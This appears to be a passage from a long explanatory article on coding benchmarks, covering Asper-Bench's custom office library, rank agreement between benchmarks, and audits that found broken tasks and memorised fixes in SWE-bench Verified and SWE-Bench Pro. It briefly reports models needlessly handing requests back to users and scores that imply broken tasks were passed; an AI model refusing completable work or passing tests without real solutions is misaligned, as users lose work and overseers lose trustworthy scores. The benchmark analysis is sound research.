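Misra and colleagues found a similar benefit. After seeing the error from one visible test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 48.8% to 65.9% on the hidden tests, and GPT-4.1 from 48.5% to 63.4%. Agents with web search also did substantially better when they could run their code in a sandbox.

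A call to an invented function such as `bn.where` fails immediately with an error message. But if a model uses `filter_condition` to drop negative numbers and the function doesn't do that, the program runs normally and returns a list of the wrong length. The model then has to compare the output with the task's requirements to detect the mistake.

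## How does a benchmark with its own library work, and does it rank models differently?

Asper-Bench has 250 tasks for a digital assistant that manages an office calendar. All of them depend on a library written for the benchmark, so models couldn't have learned it from older code. Coca, Gaynor and colleagues (2025) report in *ASPERA* that OpenAI's o1 solved 80.13% of the tasks when the prompt contained the full documentation, while GPT-4o solved 45.33% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 10.80%. The benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as BigCodeBench-Hard. Models with similar scores on HumanEval+ score far apart on Asper-Bench, but much of its difficulty seems to come from complicated requests rather than the unfamiliar library.

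### The simulated office

An assistant such as Siri can handle "set a timer for five minutes" with a single function call, but "schedule lunch with a different team member each day next week" requires a program with a loop, several lookups and date arithmetic. Coca and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, wanted to know whether language models can write such programs from the primitives of a small Python library. The library simulates a company whose employees belong to teams, report to managers, take holidays, hold meetings and book rooms.

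| Module | Functions | Classes | Words of documentation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 22 | 11 | 986 | `combine` joins a date and a time |
| Work calendar | 13 | 3 | 660 | `find_events` searches for meetings |
| Company directory | 10 | 3 | 236 | `find_manager_of` looks up someone's manager |
| Room booking | 4 | 2 | 331 | `search_conference_room` looks for a room |
| Exceptions | 0 | 1 | 209 | `RequiresUserInput` hands the request back to the user |
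| Total | 49 | 20 | 2,422 | |

A model can easily read 2,422 words in one prompt, but it has to read them carefully because some details aren't what a programmer would expect. Work meetings can't start before 9:06 or end after 17:10, and a meeting without a stated end lasts 16 minutes. The time units include hours, days and months, but Coca and colleagues deliberately left out weeks so that models would have to convert them.

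### One request and its three programs

Each task has four parts: a request, an action program that carries it out, a set-up program that creates the necessary data, and an evaluation program that checks the result. Coca and colleagues use "Cancel my lunch with Jill" as an example. This simplified sketch follows their description, except that the budget review and the function `read_calendar` are made up.

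```python
def cancel_lunch_with_jill():            # action program
    jill = find_employee("Jill")[0]
    lunches = find_events(attendees=[jill], subject="Lunch")
    if len(lunches) != 1:
        raise RequiresUserInput(f"Found {len(lunches)} lunches with Jill.")
    delete_event(lunches[0])

def set_up():                            # set-up program
    simulate_org_structure(...)          # creates a company that includes Jill
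    jill = find_employee("Jill")[0]
    add_event(Event(subject="Lunch", attendees=[jill], starts_at=...))
    add_event(Event(subject="Budget review", attendees=[jill], starts_at=...))

def evaluate(program):                   # evaluation program
    set_up()
    before = read_calendar()
    program()
    after = read_calendar()
    assert after == [e for e in before if e.subject != "Lunch"]
```

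The model under test receives the request and writes its own action program. The evaluation program first runs the set-up program and records what is in the calendar. It then runs the model's program and checks the calendar again. The last line fails the model's program if the lunch is still there or if the budget review has also been deleted. Such side effects matter in an assistant because a user who asks to cancel one meeting wants to keep the others.

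In 71 of the 250 tasks the user wants information, so the evaluation program checks the value that the model's program returns. It can accept several answers if more than one is reasonable. For example, "When is Bob free next Friday?" could refer to the coming Friday or the one after, and either counts. For "cancel the second meeting with Alice tomorrow if she declined", the model's program has to pass with each of several set-up programs. If the only set-up were one in which Alice had accepted, a program that never cancels anything could pass.

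The evaluation programs also ignore the titles of new meetings, since a user who wants a meeting with the sales team rarely says what to call it. This avoids a common fault in BigCodeBench, where tests sometimes require names the prompt doesn't mention.

GPT-4o drafted the programs in a chat session with a developer, who could run and edit them at every step. GPT-4o wrote some of the requests, and people wrote the others. The lead author ran the tasks and corrected the code, and two other specialists confirmed its quality while analysing the models' errors. The reference solutions average about 36 lines per task, compared with 52 for the set-up programs and 70 for the evaluation programs. Coca and colleagues report that an average request has 20 words and that its solution uses 8.8 different primitives.

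### Scores with the whole library in the prompt

In the main experiment, the prompt contains all the documentation, a list of rules and five worked examples. The model gets one attempt and can't run its code first. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the OpenAI and Google models solved, averaged over three runs in the original experiments. The last column gives the score after Coca and colleagues corrected faulty import lines by hand.

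| Model | Solved | With imports corrected |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (preview version) | 80.1 | no change |
| o3 | 75.1 | 81.3 |
| o3-mini | 64.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview version) | 59.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 52.0 | no change |
| o1-mini | 51.4 | no change |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.7 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 45.3 | no change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.7 | no change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.9 | no change |
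| GPT-4o mini | 21.1 | no change |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 12.7 | no change |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8 | no change |

Four models with downloadable weights scored from 2.4% (CodeGemma 7B) to 38.0% (Mistral Large). Hardly any failures were syntax errors. In the original experiments, these occurred in at most 1.2% of the OpenAI and Google models' programs.

The import mistakes have little to do with understanding the library. Asper-Bench loads the library automatically, and the prompt tells the model to import only what it needs from Python's standard library. Some newer models imported the office library anyway, so their programs failed. The o3 model also added an unnecessary line, `from __future__ import annotations`, which caused more failures. Correcting the first mistake raised o3's score from 75.07% to 77.73%, and correcting both raised it to 81.33%. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, these lines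 account for about a quarter of all failed tasks. Ignoring an instruction is a real fault, but the test harness could have removed the lines before running the code.

The newest models in these experiments date from spring 2025, and models from late 2026 would probably do much better. Apple has also published the benchmark, so the library and the solutions may be in newer models' training data.

### When the model has to choose its primitives

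A larger library may not fit in the prompt or may make the assistant too slow. Coca and colleagues therefore tested a second setting in which the model sees the documentation one module at a time, together with the request. For each module, it writes import statements for the primitives it might need, or "None" if the module isn't relevant. There are also six modules that the simulation doesn't support yet, for things like navigation and messaging. The model then writes its program with only the documentation of the primitives it has chosen.

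This prompt has one worked example instead of five because more examples would have revealed some of the primitives. For a fair comparison, Coca and colleagues also ran the full-documentation setting with one example.

| | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full documentation, five examples | 80.13% | 45.33% |
| Full documentation, one example | 72.80% | 36.53% |
| Chosen primitives, one example | 28.40% | 11.46% |
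| Share of needed primitives chosen | 67% | 55% |
| Share of chosen primitives needed | 60% | 56% |

When the models had to choose which primitives to use, o1 scored 44 percentage points lower and GPT-4o 25 points lower. Omitting a single needed primitive can make a program fail. ("Needed" means that the reference solution uses the primitive, though some correct programs could do without it.) o1 included `add_event`, which puts a meeting in the calendar, in only 41% of the tasks that needed it. With the full documentation and one example, it solved 66% of the same tasks, so it often knew how to use the function but hadn't chosen it.

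If a task needs nine primitives and a model finds each with a probability of 67%, independently of the others, it finds all nine only about 3% of the time. The actual success rate is 28%, so the omissions must be concentrated in certain tasks, or many of the missing primitives weren't essential. For example, a program can handle the objects that `find_events` returns without importing their class.

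Part of the drop comes from the procedure, because the model has to choose primitives before it starts writing code and can't go back when it notices that one is missing. Coca and colleagues found that models often overlooked connections between primitives, such as the calendar functions' use of `Event` objects. A slightly better system could add the documentation of such classes automatically, and a coding agent could look up a function whenever it needed one. The result is better evidence of how well models choose everything in advance than of how well they work with an unfamiliar library in general.

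### Crashes, wrong results and needless questions

One of the requests is to set up a training session for everyone in the Engineering team, with invitations and a room for 20 people. A model began its program like this:

```python
engineering_team = [
    emp for emp in get_all_employees()
    if emp.team == Team.Engineering
]
```

This guess, though it would be sensible in many projects, fails here because an `Employee` object in this library has only a name. The `.team` attribute belongs to the employee's profile, so the condition should be `get_employee_profile(emp).team == Team.Engineering`. The program crashes at the first employee, even though the documentation included the right function.

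Other programs crashed for similar reasons. One used `TimeUnits.Weeks`, which doesn't exist, and another searched for meetings with an invented `event_importance` argument. A third tried to find the Engineering team by creating an employee called "Engineering" and looking up that person's team.

Coca and colleagues distinguish such crashes from two other kinds of failure. In the first, the program runs normally but does the wrong thing. For example, o1-mini was supposed to move some meetings to the next day, but it created copies there and left the originals in place. In the second, the program hands the request back to the user when it should have completed it. For example, o1 found two employees called John in the sales team and asked which one the user meant, although the calendar would have shown which John was in the meeting.

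Coca and colleagues give each kind of failure as a share of a model's failures. The next table converts these into shares of all tasks.

| Model | Solved | Crashed | Did the wrong thing | Handed back needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 80.1% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| o3 | 75.1% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 20.3% | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 45.3% | 21.2% | 27.2% | 6.3% |
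| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 12.7% | 57.2% | 24.0% | 6.1% |

Coca and colleagues note that handing back makes up a larger proportion of the stronger models' errors. When these errors are converted to a share of all tasks, the share is about the same for all five models. The proportion is larger for the stronger models because they make fewer errors of other kinds.

An agent that could run its code would notice a crash and could try again. Coca and colleagues allowed only one attempt because retries take time and a test run could have unwanted consequences, such as deleting a meeting. They examined 141 errors in crashed programs by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and repaired them by hand. About 48% of GPT-4o's repaired programs then worked, as did about 25% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. If the same share of all GPT-4o's crashed programs worked after repair, its score would rise by about ten points, to roughly 56%.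 Invented attributes and arguments therefore lower GPT-4o's score noticeably, but they explain less than a third of its gap to o1.

Some of the marking is also open to dispute. The request "reschedule all meetings from today to next Monday" could mean that today's meetings should move to Monday, or that every meeting between now and Monday should. o1 took the second reading and failed the task. In another task, o1 had to schedule a Christmas party for ten days before Christmas, a date that fell on a weekend in the simulation. The rules in the prompt forbid weekend meetings unless the user explicitly states otherwise, so o1 asked for a different date. Coca and colleagues count this as an error because they consider the rule irrelevant here, but a careful human assistant might have done the same. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many of o1's failures are doubtful.

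### Does the library cause the difficulty?

Coca and colleagues contrast Asper-Bench with "dependency-free code generation", on which the same models do well, and conclude that generating programs based on a custom library is a significant challenge. But the tasks also differ in other ways. HumanEval's prompts specify exactly what a short function should do, while in Asper-Bench the model must work out the steps, follow a scheduling policy and do arithmetic with dates. A fair test of the library's effect would use the same requests with and without it, and Asper-Bench has no such pairs.

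Varying the choice of primitives comes closest to a controlled test, since it compares the same model on the same tasks with different information about the library. It shows that a model needs information about the relevant functions, but not that it has difficulty using them once it has that information.

The results for different kinds of request suggest that unfamiliarity alone doesn't make a task hard. Coca and colleagues selected ten requests of each of five kinds and tested o1 and GPT-4o three times on each request, with the full documentation. The table's second column gives the reference solutions' average cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. A program without branches or loops has a complexity of 1.

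| Kind of request | Complexity | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Scheduling with constraints | 7.1 | 86.7% | 46.7% |
| Complicated expressions of time | 5.4 | 63.3% | 20.0% |
| Following a policy or instructions | 6.0 | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Advanced problem solving | 9.2 | 56.7% | 26.7% |

Both models solved every simple request at every attempt, using the same library. One of these requests, "Schedule lunch with my entire team tomorrow at noon", needs seven primitives, not far below the average of 8.8, but its solution has no branches. "Cancel the second meeting with Alice tomorrow if she declined" needs only five primitives but has a complexity of 8. The logic of a request therefore seems to matter more than the number of unfamiliar functions. Complexity doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4o did worse on expressions of time than on scheduling with constraints,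 even though the solutions for expressions of time were simpler on average. With only ten requests of each kind, that difference could be due to the particular examples.

A custom library's design can also make a simple task require a longer program. In ordinary Python, adding two weeks to a date takes one step, `timedelta(weeks=2)`. The office library doesn't support weeks, so the model has to convert them into days. To find everyone in Engineering, it has to look up each employee's profile first. Each extra step is another place to make a mistake. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from the design of this particular library, in which case a more convenient library would make the tasks easier even if it were just as new to the model.

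One could test this by adding weeks to the time units and a `team` attribute to `Employee` and rerunning the same requests, which would measure the effect of awkward design. A second experiment could measure the effect of unfamiliar names by keeping the library's structure but replacing its names with those of a familiar calendar library. Zan and colleagues did roughly the reverse when they renamed pandas, and Codex's score fell sharply, so names can have a large effect on an old model. The effect is probably smaller for models that can read documentation as well as o1 does.

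### How closely do the rankings agree?

If custom dependencies required a special skill, one would expect some models to do much better or worse on Asper-Bench than on other programming benchmarks. Coca and colleagues found little sign of this. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks. The result is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for opposite ones. Coca and colleagues report 0.8909 for EvalPlus and 0.9879 for BigCodeBench-Hard.

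They started with twelve models and left out two, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.0 Pro, that have no scores on BigCodeBench-Hard. With the remaining ten, n(n² − 1) is 990. If the rankings are identical except that two neighbouring models have changed places, each of them has a d of 1, so Σd² is 2 and

ρ = 1 − 12/990 = 0.9879

This is exactly the reported figure. The two benchmarks therefore seem to disagree only on the order of one pair of neighbouring models out of ten. The correlation doesn't show which pair, but it could be GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o mini is slightly ahead (1,141 to 1,126) in BigCodeBench's published Elo ratings, which come from comparing models in pairs, but behind on Asper-Bench (21.1% to 28.8%). However, the Elo ratings may cover the full set of tasks, and the order could be different on the Hard subset.

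The agreement with EvalPlus is weaker. EvalPlus lacked a score for one of the twelve models, and a correlation of 0.8909 across the other eleven means that the squared rank differences add up to 24. That could happen if one model moved four places, the four models it passed each moved one place, and two other pairs of neighbours swapped. The correlation might be lower because Asper-Bench has more in common with other library tasks than with self-contained ones. It might also be lower because high EvalPlus scores differ so little that a few tasks can change a model's rank, or because the set of models is slightly different.

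Coca and colleagues also list Pearson correlations, which match the Spearman figures to four decimal places. Pearson correlations normally use the scores themselves and would hardly ever match this closely. These were probably calculated from ranks too, so they don't show whether the gaps between models are similar on the different benchmarks.

### Why a high correlation says little about close rivals

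The ten models in the comparison with BigCodeBench-Hard range from CodeGemma 7B, at 2.4% on Asper-Bench, to o1, at 80.1%. Almost any programming test would put these two in the same order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and points out that such correlations depend heavily on the range of models. If the models range from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, almost any two benchmarks will rank them in a similar order.

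Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, studied this effect with more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models. They compared how well benchmarks agreed on randomly chosen models and on models next to each other in the ranking. Correlations were lower for neighbouring models, and the difference was largest for small groups. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks. They recommend comparing at least ten models and reporting agreement for both narrow groups and the whole range.

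A correlation over ten models can be high even when two benchmarks rank the best models very differently. If they put the top four in opposite order and agree on the other six, Σd² is 20 and ρ is still 0.88. The figure for BigCodeBench-Hard is too high for such a reversal, so the benchmarks agree near the top for these ten models. But the leading models were unusually far apart. On Asper-Bench, o1 beat second-placed o1-mini by 29 percentage points, and a gap that large makes it easy for another benchmark to rank o1 higher too.

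The import corrections show that rankings agree less when models' scores are closer together. The corrections changed only how strictly the harness treated a few lines of code, not the tasks or the models. Yet among the seven best models in the table of scores, o3 overtakes o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash overtakes o3-mini, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rises from seventh to fifth. The rank correlation between the strict and the corrected scores is 0.97 for all 13 models but only 0.82 for the top seven. The two sets of Asper-Bench scores therefore agree less closely for the leading models than Asper-Bench and EvalPlus scores do across a wide range of models.

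Neither version shows whether o1 or o3 is better. The original gap of 5.1 points is about 1.4 times its standard error, assuming the two scores are independent, and the corrected gap of 1.2 points amounts to three tasks. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but whoever ran it would still have to decide how to handle the imports.

Scoring rules can have a much larger effect. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that two cybersecurity benchmarks rank the same ten models quite differently, with some models moving by up to five places, even though both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.29, which means they put roughly 65% of the pairs of models in the same order, when chance alone would give 50%. The differences coincided with different rules for extracting and marking the answers.

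Current models often score so close together that such choices can decide which one ranks first. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026) tests models as assistants that plan tasks on a phone. GPT-6 Astra came first with 76.9%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 75.7% and Claude Fable 5 with 74.5%. The overall score combines four parts, and Astra leads because of one of them, the use of predefined skills, in which it scored 93.3% and Fable 69.0%. Without that part, and with the relative weights of the others unchanged, the order is reversed, with Fable at 75.9%, Opus at 73.9% and Astra at 72.8%.

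### What a harder test can add

HumanEval+ and Asper-Bench both rank o1 above GPT-4o, but only on Asper-Bench is the gap large enough to leave no doubt that o1 is ahead on the tasks tested. Its lead is about five tasks on HumanEval+ and 87 tasks, or 35 percentage points, on Asper-Bench. The comparison is approximate because the HumanEval+ scores come from different sources and Asper-Bench used a preview version of o1.

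The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. The five best models on Asper-Bench score between 52.0% and 80.1%, which gives an index of 0.05, compared with 0.92 for HumanEval Pro. Asper-Bench separated the models of its time much better, but the models tested on it were also more varied, with small and large models and some that don't reason at length before answering. If models from 2026 all score above 90%, Asper-Bench will have lost this advantage.

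A harder test may also rank models differently, especially once an easier one has stopped separating the best models. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports that AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, agrees only moderately with other mathematics benchmarks (Kendall's τ of 0.62 to 0.71), and attributes this to AIME's greater difficulty. AIME is also a small test, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

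Perlitz and colleagues warn that high agreement between two benchmarks does not show that they measure the same thing. Strong models tend to be good at many tasks, so their ranks can match even when the tasks require different skills. A company that wants to build a calendar assistant could have learned from the BigCodeBench-Hard ranking that o1 was better than GPT-4o. It would also need to know that GPT-4o handled every simple request but failed four out of five attempts at requests that involved a scheduling policy or special instructions, which the ranking does not show.

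## Why did benchmarks drawn from real projects lose their value too?

Real software projects are full of custom dependencies, so benchmark builders can draw tasks from them instead of inventing a library. The best-known example is SWE-bench, in which models resolve problems that users reported in Python projects. The best model solved 2% of the tasks in 2023. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that programmers had checked, was 80.9%. OpenAI then found that about 82 of the subset's 500 tasks were broken and that models remembered some of the published fixes. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later because about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

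### Functions inside an existing project

The simplest way to use a real project is to remove one function and have a model write it again. Three benchmarks do this:

| Benchmark | Functions | Project code in the prompt | Where the tests come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval | 230 in Python, 230 in Java | none in the first experiments | the projects, with additions by hand |
| RepoExec | 355 in Python | whatever the original function calls directly | language models |
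| DevEval | 1,874 | varies between experiments | the projects |

Yu and colleagues found that ChatGPT solved 35.9% of CoderEval's standalone Python functions at the first attempt, but only 15.5% of the functions that depend on public libraries or project code. In Java, the figures were 64.9% and 19.7%. But the prompts contained only the function's description, name and parameters, so a model asked for the weather station's median would have had to guess that `load_readings` exists. The gap therefore shows that models need access to the project's code, but it doesn't measure how well they use it.

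RepoExec avoids this problem. Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, put the required project code in the prompt and measured how much of it the model used:

dependency invocation rate = (provided dependencies that the model's code uses) / (provided dependencies)

If the model calls `load_readings` but writes its own version of `is_valid`, the rate is 1/2. The program may still pass the tests, but the project then has two copies of the same logic to maintain. GPT-4o's rate was 81%, compared with 62% for CodeLlama-13b-Python, an older and smaller model. But CodeLlama solved slightly more tasks, 38.7% compared with 37.1%. The best of the 18 models solved only 42.6%.

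Hai and colleagues think that models trained to follow instructions often write needlessly complicated code. The tests may also be partly to blame. Language models wrote them, and when an expected result was wrong, a program replaced it with whatever the original function returned. Any quirk of the original function could therefore become a requirement, even if it wasn't in the description. GPT-3.5's score rose from 27.0% to 42.0% when it could see error messages and correct its code three times.

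DevEval uses the projects' existing tests, so according to Hai and colleagues, its builders had to discard over 99% of the functions they found because they lacked suitable tests.

A function's description may also leave out what the rest of the project expects. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation*, note that CoderEval doesn't show the code that calls the function. In their example, two programs each use a `fetch_user_config` function with the same parameters, but one only needs it to load a file, while the other expects the result always to include a language and a list of features.

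Researchers still use these benchmarks to compare ways of finding relevant code in a project, as *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) does with RepoExec and DevEval. Companies releasing a new model usually reported scores on SWE-bench Verified instead.

### An issue, a repository and two sets of tests

When a programmer resolves an issue (a bug report or feature request) on GitHub, the public record often includes the issue, the code before and after the change, and new tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 such records from 12 Python projects into tasks. The model receives the issue and the repository (all the project's files) as it was before the change, and has to write a patch, a set of edits to those files. The reference solution is the original programmer's patch, known as the gold patch.

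OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a good example from the algebra package SymPy. The issue reports that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashes, and the hidden test checks that very case:

```python
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

This is a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The harness also runs pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the change and must still pass afterwards. They catch patches that fix one function but break another. A task counts as solved only if all tests of both kinds pass.

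The gold patches average 33 changed lines, but the projects average 438,000 lines. In the first experiments, a keyword search chose which files to show the model, and for almost half of the tasks it found none of the files that the gold patch edits. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. It solved only 4.8% when given exactly the right files, so the poor search was only part of the problem. By August 2024, agents that could open files, run commands and try again solved 20%.

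### Rebuilding each project as it was

Old code often fails with newer software. A bug fix from 2019 may need the Python and library versions of that time, so each task needs an environment with pinned versions, which stay fixed when newer ones come out.

Jimenez and colleagues set up one environment by hand for each release of each project. They read the project's instructions to find the right Python version, libraries and installation command. A separate environment for every task would have been more reliable but too much work. They then checked each task in this order:

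1. Restore the project's files to their state before the fix, and install the project.
2. Add the new tests, run them and record the results.
3. Apply the gold patch and run the same tests again.
4. Keep the task only if at least one test has changed from failing to passing.

SWE-bench started with about 93,000 pull requests. Some 11,400 were linked to an issue and came with tests, and 2,294 of those passed the checks.

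Even so, OpenAI found in 2024 that the environments were sometimes hard to set up reliably, which made tests fail regardless of what the model had written. It worked with SWE-bench's creators to build a new harness based on Docker containers. A container packages a program with the system software, libraries and files it needs, so it runs nearly the same way on any computer.

Software engineers built the containers for SWE-Bench Pro by hand. Automatic checks then ran the tests several times on the gold patches to exclude tests with inconsistent results. The Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that the 731 public tasks need 2.3 terabytes of container images, or about three gigabytes each.

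Containers reproduce a faulty set-up just as faithfully as a good one. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found several ways in which SWE-Bench Pro's environments or grading programs could reject correct code:

- **Missing software:** one test for the access-control program Teleport needs a package called SoftHSM. The container lacked it, so the test was skipped, and the harness counted this as a failure.
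- **Too many processes:** the test runner could start up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file and crash before running a single test.
- **Conflicting edits:** in a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, a correct solution has to update a sample settings file. The hidden tests edit the same file, and the harness couldn't combine the two changes. This kind of conflict spoiled 44 runs by two models.

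These failures are unrelated to the quality of the model's code. A model might find a way around an error if the error appeared while it was working, but the final grading happens after the model has finished.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to remove unfair tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem. One discarded task was based on an issue reporting that an option called `copy` in the machine learning package scikit-learn has no effect. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that scikit-learn's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model can't see. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%. This was partly because the new selection had a larger share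 of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best programmer or model. In 49 tasks the tests required details of the original solution, in 26 they checked for features the description never mentioned, and seven tasks had other faults.

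One of the 49 comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue asks for pylint's diagrams to show the data types that programmers have noted in their code. The hidden tests start with this line:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The programmer who resolved the issue had created a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, and a good solution could call the function `read_type_hint` or not need a separate function at all. Python would then stop at the test file's import of `get_annotation`, before running any of the tests.

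Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude this kind of task. They ran the new tests on the old code and removed any task that produced an `ImportError` or `AttributeError`, since these often mean that a test uses a name that doesn't exist yet. The pylint task stayed in, although the failure that OpenAI shows is an `ImportError`. The filter also misses other invented names, such as `edit_only`, a new parameter that a task from the web framework Django requires but its description doesn't clearly ask for. Passing an unknown parameter to a Python function normally raises a `TypeError`, which the filter didn't cover.

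The 2024 reviewers missed these faults too. They had to predict which correct solutions the tests might reject, whereas the engineers in 2026 could focus on tasks that a strong model kept failing. Better models make faulty tasks easier to find because a larger share of their failures comes from problems with the tasks.

To test whether models remembered the tasks, OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each one. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini recalled a change to Django's rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model remembered, so these examples prove contamination but don't show how much it raised the scores. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had found little difference between most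 models' scores on older and newer issues, but scores were then so low that a small effect would have been hard to see.

### How high could a flawless model score?

If 82 of the 500 tasks reject every reasonable solution, a flawless model can solve the other 418. The noise ceiling is then

418 / 500 = 83.6%

The best score of 80.9% was less than three points below it. SWE-bench Verified therefore looked close to saturation even though almost a fifth of the tasks were unsolved.

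The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 often failed. Extending it to the whole benchmark would give 297 broken tasks and a ceiling of 41%, about half of what models actually scored. The 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit must be solvable because o3 solved them consistently, but their tests may be too weak, which would raise scores.

The 83.6% estimate is also uncertain because a model can fail a task with overly strict tests for a fair reason, such as misunderstanding the bug. METR found unfair tests for only one of 27 bugs, but it judged actual patches, while OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a good patch. If some of the 82 tasks can be passed, the true ceiling is higher.

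Other audits found that the tests also accept wrong solutions. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined a GPT-4-based agent that had passed 112 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a score of 22.4%. In 37 of them, the issue or the discussion below it already contained the solution. Another 14 patches were wrong and 11 were incomplete. Without these 62 tasks, the score drops to 10.0%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a study in which stronger tests changed about 25% to 41% of the rankings on SWE-bench Verified and another subset. A benchmark can thus underestimate a model on some tasks and overestimate it on others, so adding the missing points isn't enough to correct its score.

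### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was supposed to solve most of these problems. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The gold patches average 107 lines across four files. The public projects have licences that restrict reuse of the code, which Deng and colleagues expected to discourage AI companies from training on it. Another 276 of the tasks come from startups' private code.

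The task descriptions are more detailed as well. They include a list of requirements, based on the tests, for how the finished code should behave. Where necessary, an "interface" section names the functions and classes that the tests use. In the pylint task, such a section would have specified that the model needed to create `get_annotation`.

OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Different set-ups may explain some of this increase. Deng and colleagues' own results include 41.8% for GPT-5 and 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. CAIS found that GPT-5.4 nano solved 37.4% of the tasks with a simple command-line agent and 52.1% with OpenAI's Codex agent.

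OpenAI announced the results of its second audit on 8 July 2026, a date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had them reviewed in two ways:

| | Agents, with a researcher's final decision | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
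| Mainly because the tests check too little | 4.1% of all tasks | 9.4% of all tasks |
| Noise ceiling if no broken task is solvable | 72.6% | 65.9% |

OpenAI found tests that were too strict, tests that checked too little, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the library catalogue OpenLibrary in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

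The additional requirements didn't prevent such mistakes, because someone still has to notice everything the tests check for. Vague prompts in BigCodeBench-Hard cause the same problem.

### Scores above the noise ceiling

A score of 80.3% is higher than either ceiling, and later scores are higher still. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists a developer-reported record of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. A leaderboard on Wombatech, also based on developers' reports, lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified.

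The excess is the minimum number of broken tasks a model must have passed. For example, a model that scores 80.3% on 731 tasks has passed 587. If 531 tasks are sound, the model passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. The table gives these minimum shares.

| Score | Tasks judged broken | Noise ceiling | Broken tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 95.0% | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 57 (70%) |
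| SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3% | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 56 (28%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3% | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 105 (42%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 89.9% | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 126 (63%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 89.9% | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 175 (70%) |

Some of these tasks are broken because their tests let incorrect programs pass. Dan and colleagues describe a Flipt task that asks for a way to store data temporarily. The tests only cover error cases, so a program that never stores anything passes. About 30 tasks were judged broken mainly for this reason in the agent review, and about 69 in the engineers' review. Counting them as solvable raises the two ceilings to 76.7% and 75.4% and brings them much closer together.

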